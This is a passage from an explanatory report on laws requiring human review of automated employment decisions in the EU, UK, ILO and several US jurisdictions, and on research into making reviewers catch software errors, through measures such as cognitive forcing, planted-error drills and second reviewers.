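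For other decisions, the platform must have enough competent and trained staff to oversee its systems, with authority to override them. It can't dismiss or discipline these staff for using that authority. This protection addresses reviewers' fear of being blamed for a mistaken override. At least every two years, the platform must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its systems' decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

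Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must give a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

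The Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU do platform work. Most of them don't have these rights yet, because a directive generally binds a private company only once a country has written it into national law. The deadline for that was 2 December 2026, and Haász (2026) reports in the Hungarian news outlet 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had laws that covered parts of the directive.

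The directive doesn't protect a warehouse picker or an office worker whose employer uses similar software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for all workplaces that would require a person to make every decision about hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. The Commission began consulting employers and unions that month on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover algorithmic management, and planned to propose it by the end of 2026.

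### The UK and the International Labour Organization

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act puts into statute roughly the test that the Amsterdam court had to work out for itself, but it doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs.

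The same Act makes automated decisions easier to justify. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, an employer can automate it without showing that this is necessary or that the person agreed. The employer must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. British employers therefore have less reason than EU ones to pretend that someone reviewed a decision. But an applicant might not get a person's attention until the software has rejected her and she has asked for it.

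Outside Europe, the most significant new rules come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency of governments, employers and workers. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* explains that, under the convention, platform workers should be told about the automated systems that affect their work and have access to explanations and human review of significant automated decisions, such as a refusal to pay them.

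The convention could matter most in countries that have no equivalent of Article 22. But it doesn't bind platforms directly. Each country has to ratify it and put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*).

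## What do American state and city laws require of employers?

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so some states and cities have written their own rules on automated decisions at work. California requires a person to corroborate software's output before an employer relies on it to dismiss someone. Colorado presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it. New York City makes employers publish audits of their hiring software but sets no rules for the people who review its output.

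### California: corroborating a dismissal

California's legislature first passed a bill on the subject, SB 7, in September 2025. It would also have made employers notify applicants and workers when they used AI in decisions about them, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that the notices would burden even businesses that used innocuous tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a narrower bill in February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

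From 1 July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer can't use it for the decision.

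Suppose software reports that a warehouse picker spent 70 minutes off task, when her scanner was broken. The reviewer sees a 70-minute gap in the scanner log and confirms the output. This would apparently satisfy the law, which lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the software. Earlier drafts required an independent investigation, which would have been more likely to reveal the broken scanner.

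But under SB 947, a reviewer who wants to challenge a dismissal has more power to do so than Amazon's managers had in Baltimore. Those managers could cancel a termination notice only if someone had misapplied the policy. The reviewer could call a picker's score misleading because the picker had spent the week in the aisle with the heavy boxes. However, the law doesn't require the employer to give her training or time, and it doesn't explicitly protect her if she refuses to corroborate a dismissal that her boss wants.

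The dismissed employee gets a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. She can ask for a description of her data that the system used, but the law gives her no right to learn how the system weighed that data.

She also gets some help with proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, since the employer has the records. The clause probably covers ordinary dismissals, because the same sentence later mentions termination. An employer might still argue that it doesn't, based on the word "deactivation", which seems to be left over from earlier drafts.

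CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) tracks the bill's successive versions and shows that its supporters made other concessions. One version let workers sue for damages, and several entitled them to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final text dropped both provisions and replaced "worker" with "employee", which probably excludes most app-based drivers because California generally treats them as independent contractors.

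The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Amazon dismissed about 300 people for inefficiency in Baltimore in just over a year. If an employer dismissed that many people unlawfully, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty would be $150,000. A large company could treat that as a running cost, but the law also allows prosecutors to seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could come to much more.

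SB 947 doesn't cover hiring decisions. Separate Californian privacy regulations do, from 1 January 2027, but only for fairly large businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that these regulations apply only if the business uses a system's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person, such as a recruiter, must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

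### Colorado: proving that the review was real

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, including one about employment. Technology meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The law excludes some simple tools, such as spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

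It's less clear which workers the law protects. The law firm Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* interprets it as excluding independent contractors and people who live in other states. But the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also includes "any individual" when a business evaluates their access to an opportunity in Colorado, which seems broad enough to cover some of them.

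Employers' lawyers will probably argue most about the phrase "materially influences". In August the attorney general proposed two tests for it, and on 19 November he adopted rules that use the second, which Labor and Employment Law Insights thought would make it easier for employers to show that a tool fell outside the law. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about someone, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision.

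An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- She had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- She had the authority and expertise to conduct her own review.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention reviewers' time explicitly, so the second item is a real advance, although the rule leaves "reasonably necessary" open.

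Staney describes a hiring example from the rules in which a manager interviews the candidates and examines samples of their work, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 100 applications for 12 minutes each, or 20 hours in total. If she keeps records, her employer may be able to rebut the presumption for those 100. It can't do so for the other 1,900, because she rejected them on the ranking alone. Reading all 2,000 would take 400 hours, which is the work the employer bought the software to avoid. Most such employers will presumably accept that the law applies and send the notices.

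The employer must send a rejected applicant a disclosure explaining the software's role within 30 days. If she asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to provide it. She can also ask for a person to review the decision, and AI "may not assist" in that review. The employer must confirm her request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

SB 26-189 calls this *meaningful human review*. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, have training and access to the relevant information, and not default to the system's output. If 5% of the 1,900 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 32 hours. This takes much less time than reading every application, and it focuses on cases where someone thinks there has been a mistake. But it doesn't help a good applicant who assumes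 her rejection was fair and never asks for a review.

She can also correct wrong facts, such as the years of experience on the earlier scorecard, but not the score itself or the rule that deducts 20 points for a career gap.

The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required employers to give specific reasons for a decision. Saying that it followed the employer's "internal standards or policies" was not enough. An employer that had inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and address would have to tell her so. Fisher Phillips warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that they couldn't use a tool in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for each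 output. The attorney general later revised that draft. Like the EU's right to an explanation, such a requirement would be hard to meet with a language model.

### New York City: publishing an audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

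The auditor works out the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 240 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss the kinds of bias that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

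The law's main weakness is its definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and outsiders can't easily check this.

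In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if they used such tools. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and others may have concluded that theirs wasn't covered. The researchers call this *null compliance*, since an outsider can't tell whether a missing document breaks the law. An employer that gets a bad audit also has a reason to conclude that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply.

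The city had not looked hard for violations either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Complaints would probably have been rare even if the helpline had worked well, because applicants can't complain about a missing notice if they don't know that the employer used software.

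### How the three designs compare

| | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions at work | Discipline and dismissal | Employment decisions, including hiring | Hiring and promotion |
| What triggers the duty | Using a system; more duties if the employer relies on it primarily | The output materially influences the decision | The output is the only or weightiest factor, or overrules others |
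| What a reviewer must do | Corroborate the output before the employer acts on it | Reconsider the decision if the rejected person asks | Nothing |
| What the worker is told | That software was the primary basis and a person corroborated it | That the employer uses the system and, after a rejection, what role it played | That the employer will use the tool; anyone can read the audit summary |
| Who enforces it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney general | City department |

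If an employer gives a hiring score and an interview equal weight, Colorado's law would almost certainly apply. The August draft in Colorado used this arrangement as an example of what to disclose. New York's law wouldn't apply, and neither would California's SB 947, which leaves hiring to other state rules.

None of the three laws gives workers a clear new right to sue. Workers who suspect discrimination can still sue under older laws, as Mobley has done, but those whose complaint is that a reviewer approved the decision without properly reviewing it have to persuade an official to act. In Colorado, Staney notes, the employer also has 60 days to fix a violation.

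Only California's design requires a person to check every covered decision before it takes effect, which matters most to someone about to lose her income. Colorado's best explains what a good review involves. New York's could reveal patterns that no individual reviewer would see, but only if employers publish audits. None of the three requires employers to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

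### Objections from both sides

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to an October draft of Colorado's rules that counted a score as influential if the decision-maker saw it and then made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the Chamber that this confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as the software. The point is correct, but only the employer could have kept a record of how the reviewer decided, so it's fair to ask for one.

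A more awkward problem is that a decision against the output counts in the employer's favour. An employer could encourage its recruiters to overrule the score now and then as evidence of independence. Those overrides would make its yes-or-no decisions worse unless at least half of them were right.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that Colorado's law applies at a much lower threshold than California's privacy regulations, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. But New York found that employers can avoid rules with a high threshold by describing their recruiters as slightly more involved in decisions.

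The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply after the final rules, and called it infeasible to name every source of an applicant's data, including sources a vendor had used. The complaint about timing is reasonable, because the attorney general adopted detailed rules six weeks before the law was due to take effect, and his promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind him later.

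Privacy and consumer groups, by contrast, pushed for stronger rules, and one of these groups, EPIC, testified in favour of them at the October hearing. In California, the Labor Federation, an alliance of unions, had sponsored SB 7. SB 947 dropped SB 7's requirement that employers notify workers before using a system, though unions can bargain for such notices. SB 947 also lets a union contract replace the law's protections if the contract explicitly waives them and protects workers from algorithmic management. Most American workers don't have a union contract, so the concessions matter more to them.

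### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could override state laws by passing one of its own, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considered onerous, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 law.

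A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the threat depends on the courts, on Congress and on how much a state needs the money. Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one five months later, but its legislature had already postponed the original after businesses objected, so the order may not have been decisive.

The lawsuit that has most affected Colorado came from the AI developer xAI, which challenged the 2024 law in April 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in October. According to Staney, writing on 3 December, a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision, and the rules adopted in November were not yet final. Employers in Colorado therefore have to prepare for duties that start on 1 January without knowing when the attorney general can enforce them.

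## What makes oversight work better?

A Colorado employer may soon have to prove that its recruiters had enough time to review an application, but the employer won't learn from that requirement how to help them notice more of the software's mistakes. Researchers have tried changing how reviewers make each decision, which cases they see, what their jobs are like and who checks their work. Some of these changes help, but many take up time the software was meant to save.

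### Judging the case first

A recruiter who sees an AI score of 31 before she opens an application may read it as a weak application. If she records her own view first, she can compare it with the score. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this order with people diagnosing animals from medical images. They were less anchored to the AI's answer if they made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. They also agreed with the AI less and found it less helpful, according to *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023). Agreeing less wasn't clearly a benefit, because the AI was more accurate than they were. But seeing its answer at once improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also followed its mistakes.

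Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked through written cases with a chatbot. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they judged the case before consulting the AI, and 85% if they could use the AI from the start. The last two scores didn't differ significantly overall, but doctors who started with the AI did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as either group that used it.

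Judging first therefore seems most useful where the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. Where the software is better, judging first can make experts ignore good advice, a problem that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also describes. An employer should also have the software answer without access to the reviewer's answer. The chatbot received each doctor's answer along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis wasn't fully independent.

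### Prompts that force people to think

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a screen so that people can't accept an answer without thinking about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. One made people wait for the AI's answer, another made them ask for it, and the third made them decide before seeing it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

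| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but they would still have done much better on those meals without any AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. Judging by the averages, the gain was cancelled out because people did worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. People who liked or trusted the software more did worse on the meals it got wrong, so an employer shouldn't choose a review screen just by asking staff which one they prefer.

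A later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), had less encouraging results. In it, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed at some step, and another asked what would happen if the most important step failed. The prompts, used separately or together, did not significantly reduce people's acceptance of faulty work compared with a plain "Proceed" button. Each group had only 45 to 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

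Both experiments took place online and lasted an hour or less. At work, a reviewer might see the same prompt hundreds of times and start clicking through it, as developers do with an agent's requests for permission. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

### Choosing which cases people see

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases works if the software can identify them, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer should ask what share of cases people must review to reach a given reliability, as well as the error rate.

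Software that flags cases for human review will miss some errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag mistakes in American food benefits for staff to check. Even if the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases would raise that number to 27. An employer whose software refers only some cases to reviewers should therefore also send them a random sample of the rest.

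Capping caseloads guarantees a minimum time for each case, but the argument for caps is based more on arithmetic than on trials. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours (600 minutes). Full checking saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. An employer could make the same calculation for rejected applicants, though the result depends on whether the employer counts the applicant's loss as well as its own.

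The paper also tested an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one fact, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If people are at all similar, a short check catches some errors but misses most. A cap also does little good if managers still reward speed, as Cigna's did through a monthly scorecard.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use software that adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags. When a screener spots one, the software identifies it as fake. It also records the share of these fake threats she finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum share to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

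*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of bags, but judged 34% of the test images unrealistic. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A screener who learns to recognise fakes could therefore do very well on these tests and still miss a real gun.

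Planted targets may also keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, they found 68.0% of the real targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra ones, without raising more false alarms. But in another, where all the extra targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. This was a simple laboratory task, but it suggests that an employer who plants only misread dates shouldn't expect reviewers to notice more discrimination.

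Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice at work, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. They haven't tested the idea. An employer could use it to estimate a reviewer's catch rate as follows:

1. Take past applications on which several experienced recruiters agree, and remove anything that identifies the applicants.
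2. Give 50 of them a wrong recommendation and mix them unpredictably into 1,000 real cases.
3. Make sure that no decision on a planted case takes effect, then count how many mistakes the reviewer caught.
4. Plant some correct recommendations too, to find out how often she overturns those.

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate *h* is 60%. With *n* planted errors, the margin of error is about *2√(h(1 − h)/n)*, so her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range to 53–67% if she still caught 60% of them, but would take much more of her time.

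The employer can then estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewer correctly overturned 24 real decisions, and these were 60% of the software's mistakes, the software made about 40 mistakes and she missed 16. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If she caught only 40% of the real ones, the software made 60 and she missed 36. In hiring, the method works best for clear mistakes, such as recording six years' experience as two, because recruiters may not agree on the right answer in closer cases.

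Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious or lead them to distrust good advice. They recommend explaining the purpose afterwards and starting with a simple warning for staff who miss errors. If many people miss the same error, the employer should probably change the system or the workload before blaming anyone.

### Making the job worth doing

Reviewers also have to care enough to keep checking. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who reviewed a university's AI learning assistant, and found that freedom and a manageable workload weren't enough to ensure this. The tutors could largely decide how to do the reviews, but one called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because they saw their job as helping students.

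The researchers then added six features to the system. Besides the filter for choosing conversations, the tutors most valued a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also received comments on their own feedback and saw the assistant change in response to it. Afterwards, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

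The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and the opposite behaviour in another. They wanted a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can supply one, because someone has to decide how the assistant should behave. Similarly, a recruiter who has to correct "unfair" rejections needs her employer to decide how to treat career gaps.

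An employer could apply this study without buying anything, by telling reviewers what changed because of their corrections. But someone would have to act on the corrections first, which takes more time than collecting them.

### What training can do

Training can teach reviewers what a system does and where it tends to fail, but it has improved people's knowledge more reliably than their performance. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* covers attempts to teach clinicians about biases in their own thinking. In two studies that didn't involve AI, mental health professionals with this training made fewer mistakes on written test cases, but a similar course didn't reduce medical students' errors.

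Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and a warning didn't help in the JRC's hiring experiment. Practice on planted errors, with immediate feedback, seems more promising than a lecture on bias because it at least shows reviewers which errors they missed.

### Checking the checkers

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on whether either reviewer can overturn a decision alone or both must agree. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and each reviewer catches 60% of mistakes but also overturns 2% of correct decisions. One reviewer reduces the errors from 50 to 39. If two work independently and either can overturn a decision, they catch 42 mistakes but introduce about 38 new ones, leaving about 46. If both must agree to overturn it, they catch only 18 but introduce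 almost none, leaving about 32.

Real reviewers are less independent than this, especially if one sees that the other has already approved. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. Different kinds of reviewer may help more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information, which people may also find hard to notice.

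Reviewers who find mistakes must also feel safe reporting them. The Platform Work Directive bans punishing staff for overriding a system, but the ban is too new to have shown results. If reviewers confidentially identify planted mistakes but still approve them, more training won't help.

Publishing override rates would let unions and regulators compare employers, but employers could inflate the rates with token overrides. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be more informative, provided an outsider chooses the errors, since an employer could plant very easy ones.

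The researcher Johann Laux proposes *institutionalised distrust*, which means designing oversight rules on the assumption that reviewers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democratic constitutions assume that politicians may abuse power. His principles include making reviewers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, having them decide collectively, and letting courts review what they do. This is a sensible starting point, given how often reviewers fail in experiments. But it is based on democratic theory rather than workplace trials, and some of the safeguards could do harm. Short terms remove people just as they learn a system's weaknesses, and having to justify decisions could discourage overrides unless approvals need reasons too.

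### Who pays for it?

If a proper review takes 12 minutes, 1,000 reviews take 200 hours. The table shows roughly how each change would affect that total.

| Change | Reviewing time | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each case first | About 18 hours more, if it adds 9% as in the doctors' trial | Doctors working on test cases |
| Add forcing prompts | More, depending on the prompt | Online experiments |
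| Plant 50 errors | 10 hours more | Airports for measuring people, a student laboratory for keeping them alert |
| Add a second reviewer | 200 hours more | Mixed laboratory results |
| Review only 100 flagged cases and 100 random ones | 160 hours less | Comparisons of systems and a simulation |

Selective referral could save enough time for the other changes. Two people could each review the 200 selected cases and 50 planted ones in a total of 100 hours, half the time one person would need to review everything. But an employer that bought the software expecting a recruiter to spend thirty seconds on each rejection has planned for about eight hours, a twelfth of the time those reviews would take.

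### Faults that no reviewer can fix

If a warehouse sets a picking rate so high that it injures people, a reviewer could check every warning, find every miscount and pass every test with planted errors, and pickers would still get hurt. The fault is in the target, which she has no power to change. Officers checking Robodebt's income averages would have had the same problem, because the fault was in the averaging method.

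Missing data can also make human review ineffective. If an application form records career gaps but has no space for the reasons, the recruiter who checks a rejection has no more information about the gap than the software had. She could phone the applicant, but adding a question to the form would take less work and would help everyone who applies.

People have to deal with such faults before the system is in use. Green demands that institutions justify a system first. That would open the picking rate itself to debate, and the pickers could explain what it would do to their backs.
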